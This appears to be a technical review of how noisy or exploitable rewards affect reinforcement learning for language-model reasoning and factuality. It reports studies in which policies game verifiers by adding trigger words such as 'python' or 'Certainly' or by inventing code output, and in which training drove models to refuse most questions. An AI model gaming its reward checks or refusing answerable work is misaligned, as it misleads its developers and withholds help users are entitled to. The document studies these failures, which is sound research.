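| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau at 64.3% |
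| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |

False negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, did little harm. One verifier rejected answers in English, so at first it failed almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A policy gets more reward by avoiding false negatives, and once it avoids them, the reward is accurate again.

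False positives create the opposite incentive. Suppose the verifier passes every answer that contains "python" and makes no other errors. If 5% of wrong answers contain the word at first, a is 0.05 and J is 0.95. Because these answers always pass, they become more common during training. Once every answer contains the word, a is 1 and J is zero, so a low initial error rate does not mean the verifier will stay accurate.

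Whether the policy then stagnates or collapses depends on what the model writes along with the trigger. A model that learned to open with "Certainly" still worked through the sum correctly most of the time, but it stopped improving because everything it wrote passed. With the "python" trigger, the model wrote imitation code and made up the code's output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

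Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that answers containing a trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average faded before the policy could exploit them.

The same reasoning applies to accounts of Curie's life. If a checker accepted any claim introduced by "According to historians", the policy could add the phrase and otherwise write as before, and its accuracy would probably level off. A checker that accepted any claim with an exact date would reward the policy for adding guessed dates, and accuracy would fall.

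A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse policy. When the verifier accepted wrong sums within a certain distance of the right answer, above or below, training reached a plateau. The researchers then limited the error so that the verifier accepted wrong sums on only one side. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse policy, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

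Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the loss from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a collection of programming tasks that developers already use. Each task has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks with these tests, and another with about a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

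The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang found no general trick in these programs, and the model already wrote the same kinds before training. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on the next task, whereas the keyword "python" worked on every sum. Similarly, a fact-checker may always accept one particular false claim, or it may accept any claim written in a certain style. The mistakes that rubric verifiers make with partial or implied statements are closer to the second kind.

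Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. They also found that no proposed remedy had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors alike.

### Wrong keys and the dispute over noisy data

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the idea that training tolerates errors well. An earlier study had found that training on a dataset whose answer keys were all supposedly wrong worked almost as well as training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang examined that dataset, whose keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given and a program had rejected. They found that at least 16.4% of these keys were right, because the problem had several valid answers or the program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

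After removing those, they trained the same model on wrong keys only. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, and no higher than when rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Across five mathematics tests, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Five modified training algorithms did not solve the problem when 50% of the keys were wrong. One of them corrects for a known error rate and was given the true rate.

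Natural mistakes also did damage. The researchers found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 questions sampled from a dataset for translating requests into database queries. Models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

Much of the disagreement with Lv and colleagues comes from the type of error. When they reversed the reward for a question, every wrong answer earned 1, so training favoured no particular mistake. A wrong key rewards one specific answer, and Zhu and Kang used answers that the model already tended to give. The model could match these keys so easily that its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and it became more confident in its own mistakes.

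Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong answer key active if the policy sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. An active key reinforces the mistake, while an inactive key gives every answer a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

Wrong answer keys can lower a model's score even when the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on only 800 problems and replaced some answer keys with text the model would never write. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5 with 10% of the keys replaced and 36.1 with 50%. With half of the keys wrong, they raised the score to 44.9 by replacing suspicious keys with the model's own most common answer, provided that this answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. This worked because learning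 from correctly labelled problems also improved the model's answers to the mislabelled ones, at least early in training.

The type of error only partly explains the results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, but found that results stayed close to those from clean training in most settings with up to 30% wrong keys. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong keys, while Llama learned wrong keys almost as fast as right ones. At moderate error rates, the two studies differ less than a reader might expect from their titles. A developer could consider a loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys either robustness or damage, depending on their needs.

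An error in the evidence used to grade long answers can change what a model writes, even when the same error in a short question's answer key would only waste the question. Suppose a saved web page dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1910 instead of 1911. If the task were to give the year and the policy never answered 1910, every answer would score as wrong and the policy would learn nothing from the question. But an account of her life can leave the year out. Accounts that give the correct year would score worse than accounts that omit it, so the policy would learn to omit it.

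### Flipped preference labels

The J factor also applies to preference pairs. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, a equals b and J is 1 − 2e. J is 0.6 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.1 with 45% flipped.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how errors in preference labels affect DPO. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, added errors to the labels and trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and chatbot replies. Its win rate was how often the large reward model preferred its answers to those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong.

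This pattern makes sense if the model mainly needs to learn which answer is better. Random flips weaken that information but do not reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found a similar pattern in reward models. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better answer would win fell toward 50% but usually stayed above it.

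Under the Bradley-Terry formula, flipped labels shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse answers. Suppose annotators choose the better of two answers 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded choice favours the better answer only 66% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.66. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but a smaller bonus from a separate part of the reward, such as one for length, can now outweigh the difference.

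Shen and colleagues describe reward models as robust because they kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, since random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that peak, and a model that kept 79% would be right on only 55% of pairs.

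Imperfect reward models have a similar effect in reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on requests for help with three reward models that picked the better answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, but 25 points over the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model also gave more similar scores to all answers, so its lower accuracy may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

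Gao and colleagues also compared three types of error: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when the two answers were close in quality, and adding random error to each answer's score before comparing the scores. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm. This seems to contradict Egashira and colleagues' finding that the type of error decides the outcome.

The two studies tested different kinds of error. None of the errors Gao and colleagues tested favoured a feature of the text, such as a confident tone or a particular word. Even the errors meant to imitate a flawed reward model were drawn at random for each answer, while a real reward model tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same feature appears. Their experiment therefore left out the type of error that does the most damage in online training.

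The training method also limited the effect of errors. The starting model wrote all the answers before DPO began, so the number of wrong labels was fixed. If 5% of the pairs wrongly favoured answers with an invented date, that share stayed at 5% however many dates the policy learned to invent. The policy could still learn to favour dates from those pairs, much as it learns brevity from pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter. In online training, each new invented date would earn another reward, so the share of wrong rewards would grow as the policy invented more dates.

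## Whether the gains hold up and carry between short and long answers

Most of the evidence for factuality rewards comes from the teams that designed them, and each team chose its own starting model, prompts and grader. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent rerun of five methods. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO (their name for the graded reward of Chen and colleagues) score the claims in long answers. KnowRL and FAITH score short answers against an answer key and are meant to teach the model when to abstain.

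The researchers first repeated each method in its original setup, as far as the published code and data allowed. No method reproduced in full.

| Method | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | More precise biographies | No loss of helpfulness |
| FactAlign | A gain of 2.7 points for the released model | A retrained model lost 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Higher accuracy on attempted questions | The final reward was lower than published |
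| FactGRPO | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests | The published gains were about 20 points, with more detail |
| FAITH | Small gains on two of four question sets | The average gain was 0.3 points instead of 1.2, and the model never abstained |

Differences from the original training setups can explain some of these failures. The retrained FactAlign model was smaller and was trained without the general data in the original recipe. The FactGRPO run was much shorter than the original.

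KnowRL's success is less impressive than it looks. In the rerun, the released model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it refused 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing earns a higher expected reward when the model is less than two-thirds sure of its answer. In four training runs that departed from the paper's recipe, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions.

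### Five methods on one test

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave the resulting models the same tests. The table shows factual precision on biographies and on AlpacaFact, a set of everyday requests for facts, before and after the researchers filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt. The last column shows the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly.

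| Training | Biographies | Filtered | AlpacaFact | Filtered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

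Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, but those biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims each. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain on a score that combines precision and recall for relevant claims. That gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers raised the number of claims expected of a complete biography from 20 to 23.

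The original models may still have improved, because the researchers trained each method only once, with a smaller budget, and updated only a small set of added weights. FactAlign's released model, which its own developers trained, made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model and 6% more supported ones. But a developer who trains a scaled-down version of one of these methods will probably not see gains of 20 points.

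### How much the scores depend on the measurement

For every model that wrote at length, about two-fifths of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, one FactGRPO model wrote that it wasn't sure it knew of such a person, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer scored 0.84 on the precision term and 0 on relevance. A biography that stayed on the subject, with 14 of its 20 claims supported, would score 0.67 on precision and at most 0.1 on relevance, which is still lower overall.

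For models that wrote at length, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact. FactGRPO's precision on AlpacaFact fell from slightly above the untrained model's to slightly below it. The true drops are smaller because the filter is too strict. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

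Other parts of the measurement were also unstable. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

The same two annotators checked 300 claims against the search results. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If these rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of the claims would have support, instead of the measured 35%. Such precision figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is wrong, and even a comparison can mislead if training changes which true claims the checker misses.

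### The same fact alone and in a longer answer

An answer key avoids most of these problems. A developer might therefore train only on short questions and hope that the model's long answers become more accurate too. This would work best if a model that can state a fact when asked for it alone also states it correctly in a long answer.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested how often this holds. Their benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. Each topic has five short questions and one longer request for the same five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and a language model checked the answers against a key.

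Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right in both formats or wrong in both, so about a quarter of the facts were right in only one. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right when asked about each one separately and 40% right in the longer answer, and the two results match for 75% of the facts. It then gets 30% right in both formats, 15% only in the short one and 10% only in the long one. A third of the facts it gets right on the short questions would be wrong or missing in the longer answer.

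The researchers put most weight on a signed score, the share of facts right in both formats minus the share wrong in both. It was negative for every model. But this score always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%, so it measures how much a model knows rather than how consistent its answers are.

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Some of this decline could come from the order of the questions, if the language model that wrote them tended to start with the best-known facts.

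The model also got facts right and wrong in streaks. It was right 57% of the time after four correct facts and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which success and failure reinforce themselves. However, differences between topics could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and getting one fact right or wrong doesn't affect the next. After four correct facts, the topic is almost certainly popular, and the model will be right about 60% of the time. After three wrong ones, the topic is probably obscure, and the model will be right 24% of the time. Prasad and colleagues provide better evidence that one error leads to others, because the repairs they inserted into unfinished answers made later errors rarer.

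SLAQ shows that a model's score on short questions overstates how much it will get right in a longer answer. It tested finished models, so it does not show whether training on short questions would raise accuracy in both short and long answers.

### Error detectors trained on short answers

Transfer also matters for probes, because labelling their training data is much cheaper for short answers than for long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of answer works on the other. They used short answers to TriviaQA questions and long answers to LongFact prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search had labelled names, dates and other details in the long answers as supported or not.

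On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many training examples they had. This means they misranked about ten more of every hundred pairs of one true and one false item. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below those trained on short ones.

Detectors that need no training also did worse on long answers. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

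| Detector | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's next-word probabilities | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe trained on both kinds | 0.92 | 0.85 |

A developer who compared these detectors only on trivia questions would choose the first, which is far worse than the probe on long answers.

Errors in the labels may account for part of the 0.10 gap. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into accurate passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details that were still correct. The same system labelled both the long training answers and the long test answers, so a probe trained on long answers could score higher by learning to reproduce the system's errors.

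Binary RAR fits the same pattern of easier transfer from long answers to short ones. The model was trained on open-ended requests, but it also gave far fewer wrong answers to short-answer questions.

### Reasoning models and the effect of keyed rewards

Chen and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts raises the possibility that training with an answer key makes long answers worse. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer to the ordinary model's.

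| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

QwQ-32B stated more correct facts than its counterpart, but also about twice as many unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate and gave fewer correct facts. GPT-4o still preferred both reasoning models, so a reward based on such preferences would not have corrected the decline.

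Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that reasoning models hallucinate more on three other tests, and blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Their explanation has three parts:

- If the model is rarely right, most answers produce no update and a few produce large ones. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a 1% chance of a correct answer, the random variation in an update is about ten times the size of its average. At 50%, the two are equal.
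- The model must keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and many of the variants are false.
- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it towards the right one.

The first and third parts explain why training might fail to remove errors, but only the second explains why training might add them. The researchers did not measure how much the second part contributes.

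Their remedy, FSPO, checks the reasoning as well as the answer. A small model compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the usual reward for a correct answer. It can also reverse the training signal for a single sentence. If a response has an advantage of +1 but wrongly dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1910, the words in that sentence get an advantage of −1. If a response has a negative advantage, the sentences that the passages support get a positive one, so training makes them more likely.

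With FSPO, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful answers to 58.4% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 38.2%, and solved 75.5% of MATH-500 problems, up from 35.7%. The model improved more with FSPO than with ordinary GRPO. But none of the three hallucination tests involves writing a long factual account, and FSPO needs suitable passages for every factual question used in training.

### What released models cannot prove

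Li and Ng's own results are mixed. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers for four pairs of models, with the ordinary model first.

| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → distilled R1 | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
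| Llama-3.1-8B → distilled R1 | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The largest declines are in the distilled models, which learned by imitating text written by DeepSeek-R1. They had no reinforcement learning of their own, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of its rewards, yet these models make up four of the six pairs in the researchers' main comparison. In HaluEval, a model picks the correct answer from two, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 11.6% probably means that many responses contained no usable choice.

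*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also separated the stages of training. It found models generally hallucinated less if they were trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models trained only by distillation or only by reinforcement learning developed new kinds of hallucination.

Paired models differ in their training examples and in how long they reason, as well as in their rewards. To isolate the effect of an answer key, a researcher would have to train one model in stages and measure its long answers after each stage. Amatya and colleagues' rerun of KnowRL nearly does this. The model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 27.0% after it imitated example responses, then rose to 28.1% after reinforcement learning on short questions, so the whole loss came from the imitation stage. FAITH's biographies likewise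 shrank from 274 words to 3 during imitation and stayed that short afterward.

This is evidence that the key does not cause every decline, but it does not show that keyed rewards are harmless in general. Reinforcement learning changed all five models very little in the rerun, and a much longer run could have done harm.

### Training on both kinds of answer

A developer can train on short and long answers together instead of relying on transfer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, does this with a separate reward for each.

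A short answer earns 1 if it matches the key, 0.1 if it is a refusal, 0 if it is wrong and −0.2 if the program cannot extract an answer from it. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than answering only if the model is less than 10% likely to be right. Under TruthRL's ternary reward, that threshold is 50%. A long answer earns its point only if reference documents support every claim, and the penalties for bad formatting and low information density subtract at most 0.2 each.

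The long-form reward depends on having those documents. For some prompts, the policy receives a long text and answers questions about it. For others, it must answer from memory while the judge reads documents the policy cannot see. A language model wrote these prompts from the documents so the judge could check the answers. The judge's instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge, so an account of Curie would lose the entire point for including one true detail that the documents lack.

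The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The biographies and LongFact answers had to come from memory.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct / wrong | 33.7% / 65.9% | 45.4% / 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct / wrong | 2.7% / 70.6% | 1.8% / 13.0% |
| Biographies, claims supported | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| Biographies, claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| LongFact, claims supported | 89.9% | 97.3% |
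| LongFact, claims per answer | 22.6 | 14.7 |

In the biographies, supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, its answers lost an average of six supported claims and two unsupported ones.

The trained model also refused to write about 30% of the biographies. The researchers believe that it learned this caution on short questions and carried it over, but it could also have learned it from the long-form reward. If the judge finds nothing unsupported in a refusal, the refusal scores about 0.8 even with the full penalty for giving little information, while a detailed biography with one unsupported claim scores zero. The researchers did not train a model on short questions alone and test it on long answers, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

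Another experiment in the study suggests that learned caution carries over poorly. The researchers told the model to say "I don't know" when appropriate in only half of the training prompts. When they tested the model without that instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions.

Restoring the lost detail was difficult. A bonus for making as many claims as the original model lengthened the answers but lowered accuracy on all three long-form tests. A bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's barely changed the number of claims. Neither bonus specifies which facts are missing, unlike the prompt-specific checklist that Wang and colleagues used in *From Refuse to Richness*.

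### What developers disclose

The experiments on rewards mostly use open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Developers of the largest models publish some factuality measurements but say much less about the rewards they use in training.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the 2025 release of GPT-5, is one of the more detailed disclosures. It compares four models with web access on real ChatGPT prompts.

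| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, standard | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made the fewest errors and still gave more correct facts than the standard version. Reasoning models therefore do not have to be less accurate in open-ended use, at least when they can search. It is unclear from the figures whether the improvement came from a factuality reward, better searching or something else.

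OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that its models are trained through reinforcement learning, but the card's training section does not explain how OpenAI scores their answers. To keep longer answers from inflating rubric scores on HealthBench, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the eight models listed (64.2) to the lowest (50.9), because its answers average more than 4,200 characters. The card applies the adjustment to test scores and does not say whether OpenAI uses a similar one in training.

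*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that reducing hallucinations was a core training objective and that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. These measures include resisting false premises and expressing uncertainty instead of guessing. The summary's description of the training objective does not include the reward Anthropic used.
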